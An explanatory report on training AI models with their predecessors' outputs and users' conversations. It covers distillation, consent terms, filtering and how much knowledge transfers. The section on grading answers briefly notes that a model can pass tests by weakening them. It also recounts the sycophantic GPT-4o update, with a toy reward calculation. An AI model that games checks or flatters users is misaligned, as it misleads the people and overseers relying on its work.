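# Training new AI models on their predecessors' deployment data, and what it means for the pace of progress

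## What does it mean for a model to inherit its predecessor's knowledge?

Developers train each new generation of large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly on material that an earlier generation produced. Some of that material is deployment data, the records of a released model in use. These records include people's prompts, the model's answers, its tool calls, and any corrections or ratings that followed. How much of the older model's ability the newer one gains this way is disputed. The answer matters for forecasts of AI progress, because a developer whose models help build their successors might progress faster than one that starts afresh each time.

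Suppose a user asks a model to fix a program that crashes when a customer's name contains an accent. The model's first attempt edits the wrong function. The second stops the crash but garbles the names, and the user complains. The third passes the tests, and the user moves on. If the user's settings allow it, the developer keeps the session, removes personal details and the two failed attempts, and adds the remaining short transcript, which contains the problem and the correct fix, to the training data for its next model. This practice is fairly ordinary. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training* lists chats and coding sessions among the sources of training data for Claude, where users allow it.

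Only part of what the new model learns from this transcript comes from the old model. The old model wrote all three repairs, but it took the user and the tests to establish which of them worked. The developer's editing then kept that result and removed the steps that led to it. So even in this simple case, "inheriting the predecessor's knowledge" means getting both text that the predecessor could already produce and an outside judgment of that text.

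### Training stages and distillation

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token. A token is the unit in which the model reads and writes, typically a short word or a piece of a longer one. Training means adjusting the weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the training software feeds the model a passage, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more likely. It repeats this across an enormous corpus. The text used to train GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, came to more than 10 trillion tokens, according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

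A model fresh from pretraining continues text and does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it on demonstrations, which are requests paired with good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a person, another model, or, for the crashing program, the test suite.

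Midtraining comes between the two. Wolfe (2026), in *Notes on Midtraining*, describes it as a planned stage in which the model keeps learning to predict the next token, but on more carefully chosen data. He also warns that papers use the terms inconsistently and that the line between midtraining and "continued pretraining", which usually means specialising a finished model, is blurry. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, define midtraining as shorter than pretraining, longer than fine-tuning, and always mixed with some general text. When they midtrained a model with one billion parameters (the individual weights) on a mix containing 20% code, then fine-tuned it on Python, its prediction error on Python fell from 2.174 to 1.888. Midtraining on mathematics, instructions or general question-answering left that error unchanged. Their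 models are tiny by current standards, but if the pattern holds at scale, midtraining on cleaned coding sessions would mostly improve coding.

Distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's output, is the technique closest to inheritance in the everyday sense. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) separates two forms of it. The student can learn to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which requires access to the teacher's internals, or it can train on text the teacher wrote, which requires only the text. The probabilities carry more information because they include the likelihood the teacher assigned to alternative continuations. Text alone can still transfer a good deal. For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek made compact reasoning models by fine-tuning small Qwen and Llama models on reasoning written by its much larger R1.

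Training on the repaired-program transcript is distillation from text that has been edited before the student trains on it. But a technical report that mentions distillation may be describing how a developer assembled a single release, with no older release involved. Several developers now train separate specialists in mathematics, code and other domains from one base model, then merge them by on-policy distillation, in which the student generates text and the teachers score every token. Hugging Face points out that these teachers are usually the same size as the student and come from the same base.

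### Four routes from an old model to a new one

A successor can receive something from its predecessor in at least four ways, and much argument about the subject runs them together.

The simplest way for a model to inherit knowledge is through shared weights. The developer keeps training the existing model, so everything in the weights carries over except what the later training overwrites. The starting model can also come from another company. Wolfe gives the example of Composer 2, a coding model that Cursor, the maker of a code editor, built from another developer's model, Kimi-K2.5. Two releases with different version numbers may share a base model, and outsiders often cannot tell. When two releases share a base, they can have similar knowledge without the newer one having learned it from the older one's records.

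In direct sampling, the developer runs the old model on problems the developer chooses and keeps the good answers, without involving customers. *Qwen-CUA* (Qwen Team and XLang Lab, 2026) provides a clear example. It describes a model that operates a computer by looking at screenshots and sending mouse and keyboard actions. The team built about 40,000 tasks with automatic checkers. After each training run, they looked at where the resulting model still failed, had teacher models retry those tasks, recorded new human demonstrations, and trained again on the refreshed data. Each supervised run restarted from the same midtraining checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), so one iteration could affect the next only through data. The finished model scored 86.2 on OSWorld-Verified, a test of desktop tasks, against 73.3 for the general-purpose Qwen3.7. It is hard to say how much of that gap came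 from the iterations, because reinforcement learning and the human demonstrations also contributed.

Developers also keep the by-products of such work. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, AI companies buy mock-ups of commercial websites to train their agents, often for about $20,000 each, and feed the logs of earlier training runs back into stages such as midtraining. These logs look much like customer sessions, with a request, a series of clicks and an outcome, but they come from training rather than deployment.

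Records of customers' use are deployment data in the strict sense, and the repaired program belongs in this category. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes training on such data for a chat model built to be engaging. Its developers release a version, log millions of real conversations with it, select the samples that suit their aims, and train the next version on them. The same training sets also include feedback from paid vendors and in-house specialists, who talk to each version through an internal interface, so even this pipeline doesn't rely only on deployment data.

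The last route is the open web. People post a model's answers in forums, articles and code repositories, and later crawls collect them, even if the developer did not plan it. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe GPT-3.5 as having learned partly from GPT-3 texts that users had put online, and note that people tend to post the answers that worked. This loosely filters the model-written text that crawls collect.

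Their experiment also shows how easily the routes blend. The paper opens with a story about users and the web, but the experiment combines direct sampling with shared weights. A small model (Qwen3 4B, with four billion parameters) attempts 1,000 puzzles in each of three planning domains, a validator discards the wrong solutions, and the researchers fine-tune the same model on the correct ones. They do this five times. The model ends up solving 196% more puzzles in Blocksworld (rearranging stacks of blocks) and 401% more in Rovers (planning the work of Mars robots). These results show that a model can gain skill from a selection of its own successes, at least where an exact checker exists and the test puzzles are the ones it practised on. They don't measure how web text or customers' sessions affected any commercial model.

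Some documentation now exists for commercial models. The European Union requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, and according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the template treats scraped data, user data and synthetic data (model-generated material) as separate sources. OpenAI's summary for Astra and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 model, can be compared with the four routes.

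| Route | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Not a modification or fine-tune of a prior model | "Not applicable" under model dependencies |
| Direct sampling | Synthetic data from GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, and from specialised internal and third-party models | Synthetic data from language, speech and vision models, some of them unreleased Anthropic models |
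| Customer records | Possible use of ChatGPT and Codex interactions, subject to opt-outs | Possible use of chats and coding sessions, where users allow it or send feedback |
| Web crawls | Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages; own crawler until about May 2026 | Common Crawl; own crawler until July 2026 |

OpenAI's form answers no to whether interactions with "the AI model" went into training, and yes to the same question about its other products. The first answer is easy to misread. Astra had no customers before its release, but ChatGPT and Codex, which ran on earlier models, had a great many. Anthropic answered yes to both questions, so the two companies may have understood the form differently. Anthropic also reports that it may have used data from its employees' work with internal versions of its models. Such data falls somewhere between direct sampling and customer records, since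 the work is real but nobody outside the company is doing it.

Neither document gives the share of training that came from any of these sources, and both rely heavily on the word "may". *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, from the AI Accountability Lab, criticizes unclear language across the summaries, including on synthetic data. The forms are decent evidence that developers use several routes at once, but they are almost useless for judging how much each route matters.

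A large user base is an advantage in training only if customer records contain something that sampling cannot supply. If successors gain mainly from sampling their predecessors directly, a laboratory with good graders and no customers could do as well as one with hundreds of millions of users.

### Facts and skills

"Knowledge" also has two meanings here. To repair the crashing program, the old model needed facts, such as which text encoding a certain library expects, and skill in reading an error message, guessing the cause and checking the guess. A transcript contains only the facts that come up in it, so a successor trained from scratch has to get most of its facts from the pretraining corpus again. But the same way of working can recur across thousands of transcripts about unrelated programs.

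Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar distinction in July 2024. He argued that models are so large because training makes them memorise the internet, where demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge. Large models could help rewrite that material into a better form, each helping to generate the training data for the next in a "staircase of improvement". He suggested that eventually even a model as small as GPT-2, from 2019, would be strong by the standards of 2024, though it might do slightly worse on MMLU, an exam of academic knowledge, because it would remember less chemistry. This was a conjecture that he did not support with an experiment. If he is right, models pass on skills more readily than facts, and testing whether a model has inherited one gives only weak evidence about whether it has inherited the other.

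### Three claims

Half a year later gwern (2025), a pseudonymous writer on AI, gave the idea its best-known form while discussing o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. He argued that such a model is valuable in large part as a source of training data for its successor, rather than as a product. Every problem that o1 solves becomes a data point for its successor, o3. When o1 finds the right answer only after following dead ends, developers can cut those out to leave a clean transcript for training.

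The repaired program received this treatment. But gwern's comment is about solved problems from any source, and a model whose main purpose is not deployment would presumably get most of its problems from its own developer. The comment is therefore not evidence that customers' conversations are valuable. The process he describes also requires a way to tell when an answer is right, which is easy for a program with tests and much harder for something like career advice.

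The view that deployment data matters to the pace of AI progress rests on three claims, and a reader can accept one without accepting the next.

1. A successor that trains on its predecessor's records inherits some of its knowledge or skill.
2. This inheritance explains much of the improvement from one generation to the next.
3. Similar commercial data narrows the gaps between rival developers.

DeepSeek's small models learned to reason from text generated by R1, so it is hard to deny that successors inherit something from their predecessors. How much they inherit, and what kinds of knowledge, are still open questions.

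That inheritance explains much of the improvement is far less secure, because so much else changes between generations: computing power, algorithms, purchased data. There is an early argument against it in Epoch AI's *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (2023), written by Matthew Barnett for a research institute that tracks trends in AI. He distinguished reusing an old model's outputs from reusing its weights, and modelled the benefit of outputs as a saving in computation. Let C(n) be the computation spent on generation n, growing by a factor r each time, and let α, between 0 and 1, be the fraction of the predecessor's worth that survives the transfer. The new model is then worth

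A(n) = C(n) + α · A(n−1).

After many generations, the ratio of A to C settles at r / (r − α). If transfer is perfect (α = 1) and computation grows 4.2-fold a year, inheritance multiplies effective computation by only 1.3, because the old model is so small compared with the new one. Including software improvements raises r to 10.5 and lowers the multiplier to 1.1.

The arithmetic is sound, but Barnett's model treats a predecessor only as a stock of past computation. It has no term for the information that users or tests add along the way, such as the fact that the third repair was the good one. Barnett noted a different gap, that AI models might speed up the research behind better algorithms. The more recent small-scale pretraining experiments in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* suggest that data matters a great deal, but they don't settle the question either, because they excluded synthetic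 data.

Rival developers serve overlapping customers with overlapping requests, so their models might learn much the same things from customer records. But those records could also widen the gap between developers, if the company with the most users collects the most useful sessions and each better model draws in more users. By contrast, once someone posts a model's answer on a public web page, any developer whose crawler has access to the page can collect it.

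## How do user conversations become training data?

A private conversation with a chatbot, unlike a public web page, is available only to the company that runs the chatbot, and that company's terms determine whether it may train on the conversation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which makes the Gemini models, have broadly similar policies. They get customer data for training mainly from personal accounts, and use data from business accounts and the API (the interface through which other companies' software calls a model) only in special cases.

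### What the terms allow

| May it train on this? | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | Only if the user allows it | Yes, while the "Keep Activity" setting is on |
| Personal coding sessions | Yes, unless the user opts out | Only if the user allows it | Apparently yes, with a setting to stop it |
| Business accounts | No, unless the customer opts in | No, unless the customer opts in | Depends on the product |
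| API traffic | No, unless the customer opts in | No, unless the customer opts in | Free use: yes, outside Europe. Paid use: no |
| How long it keeps personal chats | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them | Up to five years with permission, 30 days without | 18 months, unless the user picks another period |

The defaults probably matter a lot, since many people never open a settings page. On ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans, sharing conversations for training is on by default. Users can opt out by turning off "Improve the model for everyone", according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, but this affects only new conversations. If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer, OpenAI may still use the entire conversation for training, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate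 setting for training on "full environments", which presumably means the files and tools around a task as well as the dialogue. Changing the ChatGPT setting does not change the Codex one.

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced a setting that lets users on the Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether their chats, including Claude Code sessions, can be used to train models. Existing users had until October 8, 2025 to choose, and after that date they could not continue using Claude until they did. The permission applied only to new chats and old ones that users resumed.

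The permission came with a longer retention period, five years instead of 30 days, which may be as valuable to Anthropic as the permission itself. A chat kept for five years can be used to train several generations of models, and each new model can help relabel it, whereas a chat deleted after 30 days is useful only for a dataset assembled in that time. In *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic promises to exclude users' past and future chats from later training once they switch the setting off, but chats already used remain in training runs under way and in finished models.

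Google's equivalent setting is Keep Activity. An earlier version was on by default for adults (Google, 2025). According to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (Google, 2026), when the setting is off, Google keeps chats for 72 hours and doesn't train on them, unless the user sends feedback. Feedback can include the last 24 hours of chats. Human reviewers read a subset of the saved chats, and Google keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals.

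For software developers who use Gemini, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) allow the company to use prompts and answers from free use, but not paid use, to improve its products and machine learning. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, the terms for paid use also apply to free use. Terms for Google's business products vary. Under terms from December 2025, *Gemini Enterprise* allowed training on content from its Starter Edition unless the customer opted out.

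It is harder to tell what data Google collects for training from its consumer coding tools. In June 2026, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*, the company stopped serving individuals through two older tools and directed them to a newer family called Antigravity. A thread on Google's developer forum, *Antigravity data training opt out*, quotes a description of a telemetry setting that lets Google collect "interactions" to improve Antigravity and the models behind it. One user there complains that the description doesn't make clear whether interactions include prompts and repository code.

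These rules skew the sample. A programmer's weekend project on a personal plan may enter the training data, while their work on an employer's account stays out by default. However, Anthropic's *Data usage* describes a Development Partner Program through which an organisation's administrator can volunteer its sessions for training. An employee who rates an answer may also release that conversation, although the account's owner can disable the rating buttons, according to the commercial version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*.

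The records are also incomplete. According to Anthropic's consumer page *Is my data used for model training?*, they include the entire conversation and the user's style preferences but exclude raw content from connectors, the links through which Claude reads sources such as Google Drive. If Claude answers a question about a contract stored there, the record may contain the answer without the contract, which makes the answer hard to check later.

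Not every rating leads to training. Claude Code sometimes shows the question "How is Claude doing this session?" and may then request the transcript. Anthropic keeps transcripts collected this way for up to six months and says it does not train on them. If a user sends a transcript with the feedback command, Anthropic keeps it for five years and may use it to improve its products.

Most of this evidence shows only that companies are permitted to train on user conversations, which is weaker than a statement that they do. OpenAI says it does, writing that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it", except for those who opt out.

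### How much text there is

If 600 million people each sent a chatbot 30 messages a week, and each answer ran to 400 tokens, the chatbot would write 7.2 trillion tokens a week. These numbers are assumptions for a rough estimate, but they show the scale that a very popular service could reach. OpenAI put the text used to train GPT-6 Astra at more than 10 trillion tokens, and at that rate the chatbot would write 10 trillion in about ten days.

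The useful amount is much smaller. Part of the traffic is off limits under the terms above. Much of the rest is repetitive, because people ask for the same recipes, cover letters and spreadsheet formulas. Most conversations end without any sign of whether the answer was right. If half the text is available, a fifth of that survives the removal of near-duplicates, and a tenth of the remainder comes with good evidence of success, 1% is left, or 72 billion tokens a week and nearly 4 trillion a year. The three fractions are guesses, and a developer with strict standards could easily end up with a hundredth as much.

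A more basic problem with counting tokens is that the old model wrote nearly all of the 7.2 trillion. Information from outside the model, such as a correction or a test result, is usually a small part of each transcript.

Some evidence also suggests that adding conversation to a model's pretraining data helps only up to a point. *BeyondWeb*, a paper from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, found that conversational text made up only 2.7% of web data, even though chat is one of the main uses of language models. Raising the share improved performance on later tasks modestly, and the benefit soon levelled off. The experiment used conversational text from the web. Transcripts of customers solving real problems might remain useful in larger amounts, but a developer could not assume that the benefit would grow in proportion to their number.

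### Cleaning and sorting the record

Developers confirm on their public pages that they filter personal data, remove duplicates, have people correct answers, and use ratings as a training signal. This report's account of how they group records by task, judge success from a user's behaviour, and assign records to training stages is mostly reconstructed from open research.

Suppose the session about the program that crashed on accented names took place on a personal account with training allowed.

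The developer's first job is to remove personal data. Anthropic automatically separates chats from the user's ID and uses filtering tools to remove or obscure sensitive material. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. OpenAI erases a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it, unless it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the account, in which case a copy can remain.

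Removing personal details can itself damage the record. Suppose the error message contains the name of a real customer, Zoë Núñez, and the accented letters caused the crash. If a careless filter replaces the name with Jane Smith, the transcript no longer contains the bug, and the successor learns from a conversation in which a model fixes a fault that isn't there. A good filter would substitute another name with accents. Simple pattern matching can handle a password or an access key, but this case requires a system that understands what the conversation is about.

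The next step is deduplication. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes removing duplicate content to reduce the risk that a model will repeat its training data. Near-duplicates in user logs can also skew training toward common problems. If 10,000 people run into the accent bug and three run into a rare database fault, training on everything would devote thousands of times more effort to the accent bug, which the old model can already fix.

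A sensible remedy is to group records by task and keep a few varied ones from each group. For the accent bug, the developer might keep one session in Python, one in Java and one involving a badly exported spreadsheet. Grouping also lets the developer compare a session in which the model succeeded with one in which it failed at the same task. It seems very likely that frontier developers do something like this, but the help pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't describe it.

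### Deciding whether the answer was good

The session about names contains several signs of whether the model's fixes worked. The passing tests are the best evidence, although tests can miss bugs, and a model can sometimes pass by weakening the test instead of fixing the program. The user's complaint is good evidence against the fix that garbled the names. The user's silence after the last fix is ambiguous, because they may have been satisfied or may have given up.

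User ratings can mislead, as OpenAI found in April 2025. It released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and flattered users too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025) reproduces much of OpenAI's explanation. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scored the model's answers with several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI concluded that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

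A small example with invented numbers shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If training adds the ratings with weight w, the two totals are

honest: 0.8 + 0.5w

flattering: 0.5 + 0.9w.

The honest answer gets the higher combined score when w is below 0.75. Above that, training pushes the model towards flattery, even though the primary signal still scores the honest answer higher by the same margin. A developer who watched only the combined score would see it rise.

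OpenAI released the update because its automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It then changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap and began a full return to the previous version. The case does not isolate the effect of ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI suspected that the combination caused the problem. It is still the clearest public confirmation that a frontier developer has fed users' ratings into training. Willison was surprised that this appeared to be the first time the ratings had influenced the model in this way, since OpenAI had been collecting them for years.

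Instead of relying on ratings, a developer can look at what happened later in the same conversation. In *Grounded in Reality*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Alibaba used this idea to train a medical assistant to ask patients useful questions and stop at the right time. They used 1,600 real conversations between pharmacists and patients for training and another 400 for evaluation.

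The method cuts each conversation at every turn and uses the rest as an answer key. A language model reads both parts and lists the important facts that the pharmacist went on to obtain after the cut. The right decision at that turn was to continue if the list contains anything, and to stop if it is empty. The model in training sees only the part before the cut. It proposes a question and a decision, and a grader compares both with the key.

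The score for the question, Rₐ, is 1 if it targets a fact on the list, 0.5 if it is relevant but imprecise, and 0 if it is irrelevant. The score for the decision, Rₛ, is 1 if it matches the key and 0 if it does not. Leaving aside an adjustment for matters such as format and length, the reward is

R = Rₛ × (1 + β · Rₐ),

where β sets how much a good question counts. With β = 1, a correct decision to continue earns 2 with a precise question, 1.5 with a vague one and 1 with an irrelevant one. A wrong decision earns nothing, however good the question. The multiplication prevents the model from collecting rewards for clever questions after it should have stopped.

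With this training, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model more than tripled the rate at which it asked precisely targeted questions, and it ended conversations correctly over 92% of the time. Wei and colleagues also report that a model trained this way went into a live medical service and achieved higher task-success rates than human experts, though the company made that comparison itself. The experiment shows how to extract lessons from dialogue, but the logs recorded human pharmacists, so it doesn't show that a model would learn as much from an older model's dialogues.

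The researchers also found a problem that would apply to chat logs generally. Pharmacists often ask about pregnancy before they recommend a medicine. If the answer key included this question, the model could learn to ask it in almost any context, because it so often earned a reward. The researchers therefore tried to keep generic facts out of the key, and they tuned the instructions for the extractor and the grader against small sets of human-checked examples.

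The same approach would work for the session about names. When the old model edited the wrong function, nobody could have known from the transcript so far that it was wrong. The rest of the session, which ended in success, shows that the fault was in the code that reads the customer file. A grader with the whole transcript could therefore reward a new model for inspecting that code at the start.

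### Rewriting what survives

Filtering then removes anything that failed these checks, here the first two repairs. But a developer that wants to train an automatic grader has a reason to keep the failures. The garbled repair and the successful one make a useful pair because both stop the crash, but only one is correct.

The remaining examples may still be mediocre. The old model may have fixed the bug with twelve lines where two would do, or explained it badly. Relabelling keeps the user's problem and replaces the answer. Both people and models do this work. Google's reviewers judge whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. In the passages that Willison quotes, OpenAI describes fine-tuning on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models", but does not say how many of the underlying requests came from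 customers.

A developer can also rewrite the request. OpenAI uses its models to generate synthetic prompts and multilingual examples, and says synthetic data can support privacy. For the accent bug, a model might invent a hospital whose booking system rejects Polish surnames. The successor would train on this example, which is based on the user's session but contains none of the user's sentences. OpenAI does not say whether it turns customers' conversations into examples this way.

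The best evidence on rewriting at the scale of pretraining comes from web pages. To create the BeyondWeb dataset, DatologyAI had language models rephrase high-quality web documents, for instance as questions and answers or in a more instructional tone. It trained models with one, three and eight billion parameters, the smallest on a trillion tokens and the others on 180 billion. When it compared BeyondWeb with other synthetic datasets, 40% of the training text was synthetic and 60% came from RedPajama, a lightly curated collection of web text.

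The largest model averaged 63.7% across 14 benchmarks, 7.1 percentage points higher than a model trained on RedPajama alone and 2.6 points higher than one trained with Nemotron-Synth, NVIDIA's set of rewritten web pages. With the same number of training tokens, the three-billion-parameter model did better than an eight-billion-parameter model trained with Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, blog posts and stories that a language model wrote on given topics. DatologyAI reports training up to 7.7 times faster than on RedPajama.

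Some of BeyondWeb's 7.1-point lead over RedPajama may come from selection rather than rewriting, because BeyondWeb started from better documents. Its margin over Nemotron-Synth is more informative, because NVIDIA also started from high-quality pages. DatologyAI sells the pipeline it tested, and the models in the test were tiny by commercial standards.

Some of its smaller findings bear more directly on user logs. Summarising web documents worked nearly as well as having a larger model write new ones, as was done for Cosmopedia, which suggests that the benefit came more from condensing the source's information than from the writing model's own knowledge. Asking a model to continue existing documents gave little improvement over repeating those documents. Rewriting with a three-billion-parameter model produced better data than rewriting with a one-billion-parameter model, but moving to eight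 billion added little. A mixture of rewriting styles kept helping later in training, when a single style no longer did.

If these results carry over to conversations, relabelling would take little compute, and the old model could clean up its own records. But it could produce a good example only from a record that already contained a good solution. Given the garbled repair, it could write a clear, well-organised explanation of a fix that garbles names, so the checks on success have to come before the rewriting. Varied rewriting also helps to protect against model collapse, the loss of diversity that can occur when models train on text from earlier models.

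### Where the record goes

The finished record can be used differently at several stages of training. In pretraining, it would probably appear as an article on text encodings, one of billions of documents, and have little effect by itself. In midtraining, the developer might keep it as a working session, with the error message, the search through the code and the repair in order, so that the new model learns to predict how such sessions proceed. As a demonstration in post-training, the record consists of only a request and an ideal response.

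Reinforcement learning requires the least text from the old model. The developer restores the program to its broken state, sets the user's request as the task and uses the tests to grade the result. This requires a runnable copy of the program and its files, which a chat transcript alone rarely contains. OpenAI's separate setting for "full environments" in Codex would make such copies available, although the company does not say it uses them for reinforcement learning. OpenAI lists information from users as one of its three main sources of training data. It says different types of information may be used at different stages, but does not link customers' conversations to any particular stage.

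What the new model learns from a conversation depends on the training stage that uses it. If the accent bug becomes a demonstration, the new model learns from the old model's fix or a polished version of it. If the bug becomes a reinforcement learning task, the new model gets the problem and a way to check its answers, and its training data may include nothing the old model wrote.

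## How much of a model's knowledge can be passed on through its outputs?

A new model trained on the accent-bug session as a demonstration gets every token the old model wrote, but not the probabilities the old model assigned to those tokens and their alternatives. When the old model chose a text encoding for the repair, it may have given its choice nearly all the probability or only slightly more than another option, and the transcript looks the same in both cases.

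### Two ways to copy a teacher

Suppose that at this point the old model gives a probability of 0.6 to UTF-8, 0.3 to Latin-1 and 0.1 to CP1252, which are three common encodings. The new model currently gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For simplicity, treat each name as a single token. Write p(v) for the teacher's probability of a token v and q(v) for the student's. A developer that has the teacher's probabilities can train the student to reduce the cross-entropy against all of them:

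full loss = −Σ p(v) · log q(v), summed over every token v.

A developer that has only the text knows one token, y, which the teacher drew from p. The loss is then

sampled loss = −log q(y).

With natural logarithms, the full loss here is 0.94. The sampled loss is 0.69 if the teacher wrote UTF-8, 1.20 if it wrote Latin-1 and 1.61 if it wrote CP1252. Weighted by how often the teacher writes each one, these also average 0.94. The two losses match on average for any p and q, because averaging −log q(y) over draws from p gives the sum in the first formula. With the same contexts and enough samples, the student learns the same thing from either loss.

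A single sample can be very misleading. Each training step pushes the student's score for a token up or down in proportion to the gap between the target and the student's probability, q. The full loss pushes UTF-8 up by 0.1 units, leaves Latin-1 alone and pushes CP1252 down by 0.1. If the teacher wrote CP1252, the sampled loss pushes CP1252 up by 0.8 and UTF-8 down by 0.5, both in the wrong direction. These errors cancel over many similar contexts, but a log may contain only a few.

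*Distilled Pretraining* (Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja, 2025) calculates how many more samples a student needs because of this noise, using a toy language where each token depends only on the one before it. With a vocabulary of k tokens, a student that sees a perfect teacher's probabilities needs on the order of k log k samples, because it has to see each context only once. A student that sees only the tokens needs about m/ε² times as many, where m is the number of tokens that can follow each context and ε is the error allowed. With 20 possible continuations and an error of 0.1, that is a factor of roughly 2,000. If only one token can follow each context, a single sample is enough to learn it, so seeing the probabilities gives no advantage.

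They also compared the two losses on ordinary text. A student trained on one token sampled from the teacher at each position did better than one trained on the original tokens, possibly because the teacher smoothed out oddities in the data. A student trained on 128 or more sampled candidates at each position, weighted as the teacher weighted them, did better still, though using far more than 128 brought no consistent gain.

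Filtering breaks the link between the log and the teacher. Suppose that sessions where the old model chose CP1252 always fail the tests, and those where it chose Latin-1 fail half the time. If the developer keeps only the sessions that pass, the three encodings appear in proportions of 0.6, 0.15 and 0, or 80%, 20% and none. In general, if a(v) is the chance that a record containing v survives, the share of y in the filtered log is

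p(y) · a(y) / Σ p(v) · a(v).

A student trained on this log learns the distribution of answers that passed, which may be more useful than the teacher's own distribution. But the log no longer shows how often the teacher would have chosen CP1252.

A developer that kept the old weights can recover the missing probabilities by running the old model over the saved transcript. This takes fairly little compute, because the old model only has to read the text. It works properly only if the transcript is intact. If a privacy filter has replaced the customer's name, or the record leaves out a document that the old model was reading, the recomputed probabilities will be for a different context. They are also harder to use if the new model divides text into different tokens. A text log holds less information than the full probabilities, but the old model's owner can mostly make up the difference with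 extra work and computation, while anyone else has only the text.

### Facts need room and repetition

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many facts a model can hold. They defined a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person's date of birth. They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, trained models on them from scratch, and calculated how many bits each model had stored. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact came up 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it came up 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the content of English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

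When the training data contained seven junk tokens for every useful one and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the model stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk. With 1,000 appearances, the loss fell to a factor of 1.3. Putting a special marker before the useful text reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one, because the model learned which passages were worth storing. User logs probably resemble this junk-heavy data, with a few rare facts scattered among millions of cover letters and recipes.

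The wording of those exposures matters too. In an earlier paper in the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then fine-tuned them on questions about half the people and tested them on the other half. A model trained on one biography per person could recite the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. A model trained on five biographies per person, with different wording and sentence order, answered 96.6% correctly.

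The researchers examined the models' internal states and found a likely reason. A model trained on one biography per person could often predict the person's employer only after reading the earlier sentences about birthplace and university. A model trained on several varied biographies of each person could do so from the name alone. A question supplies only the name, so the model couldn't use knowledge that depended on the rest of the biography to answer it. Further fine-tuning didn't fix this.

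Filtering can remove a rare fact entirely. Suppose an obscure accounting package exports its customer lists in an unusual encoding, and one conversation in ten million mentions this. Ten billion conversations would mention it 1,000 times, in the words of many different users, which is about the exposure needed for full storage. If a filter keeps a random 0.1% of the conversations, ten million remain. The fact then comes up once on average, and there is a 37% chance that it disappears. A common lesson survives the same filter. If the accent bug comes up once in ten thousand conversations, the filtered log still contains it 1,000 times.

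Even the unfiltered figure is too high, because a conversation about the accounting package helps only if the old model got the encoding right. If it did so 30% of the time, the log has 300 correct statements and 700 wrong ones. But real filters don't pick records at random. A developer that groups records by task and keeps a few from each group would discard most of the accent bugs and could keep all of the conversations about the package. If one surviving record is correct, the developer could also rewrite it a thousand times. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that a small model can do this rewriting even if it hasn't learned the fact.

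An old model asked to write out everything it knows may well leave out many facts that it knows but rarely produces unless a prompt mentions them. Li (2026) ran into this problem in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* while building a test of 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. He had GPT-5 write candidate questions, but about 82% fell into the two easiest levels regardless of the difficulty he requested. For most of the harder questions, he had to start from outside databases of institutions, places and computer scientists.

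Li's main result suggests another limit on inheriting facts. Across 93 models with published weights, accuracy on his test rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters. A separate comparison over time found that newer models were barely better at recalling obscure facts than older models of the same size, with a gain of 0.0013 a month that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. By contrast, other research he discusses finds that the number of parameters needed for a given performance on general benchmarks halves about every 3.5 months. If he is right, better training data can give a model of fixed size more skill but not more facts. A successor no larger than its predecessor would have to lose some facts to gain others, however good its records were.

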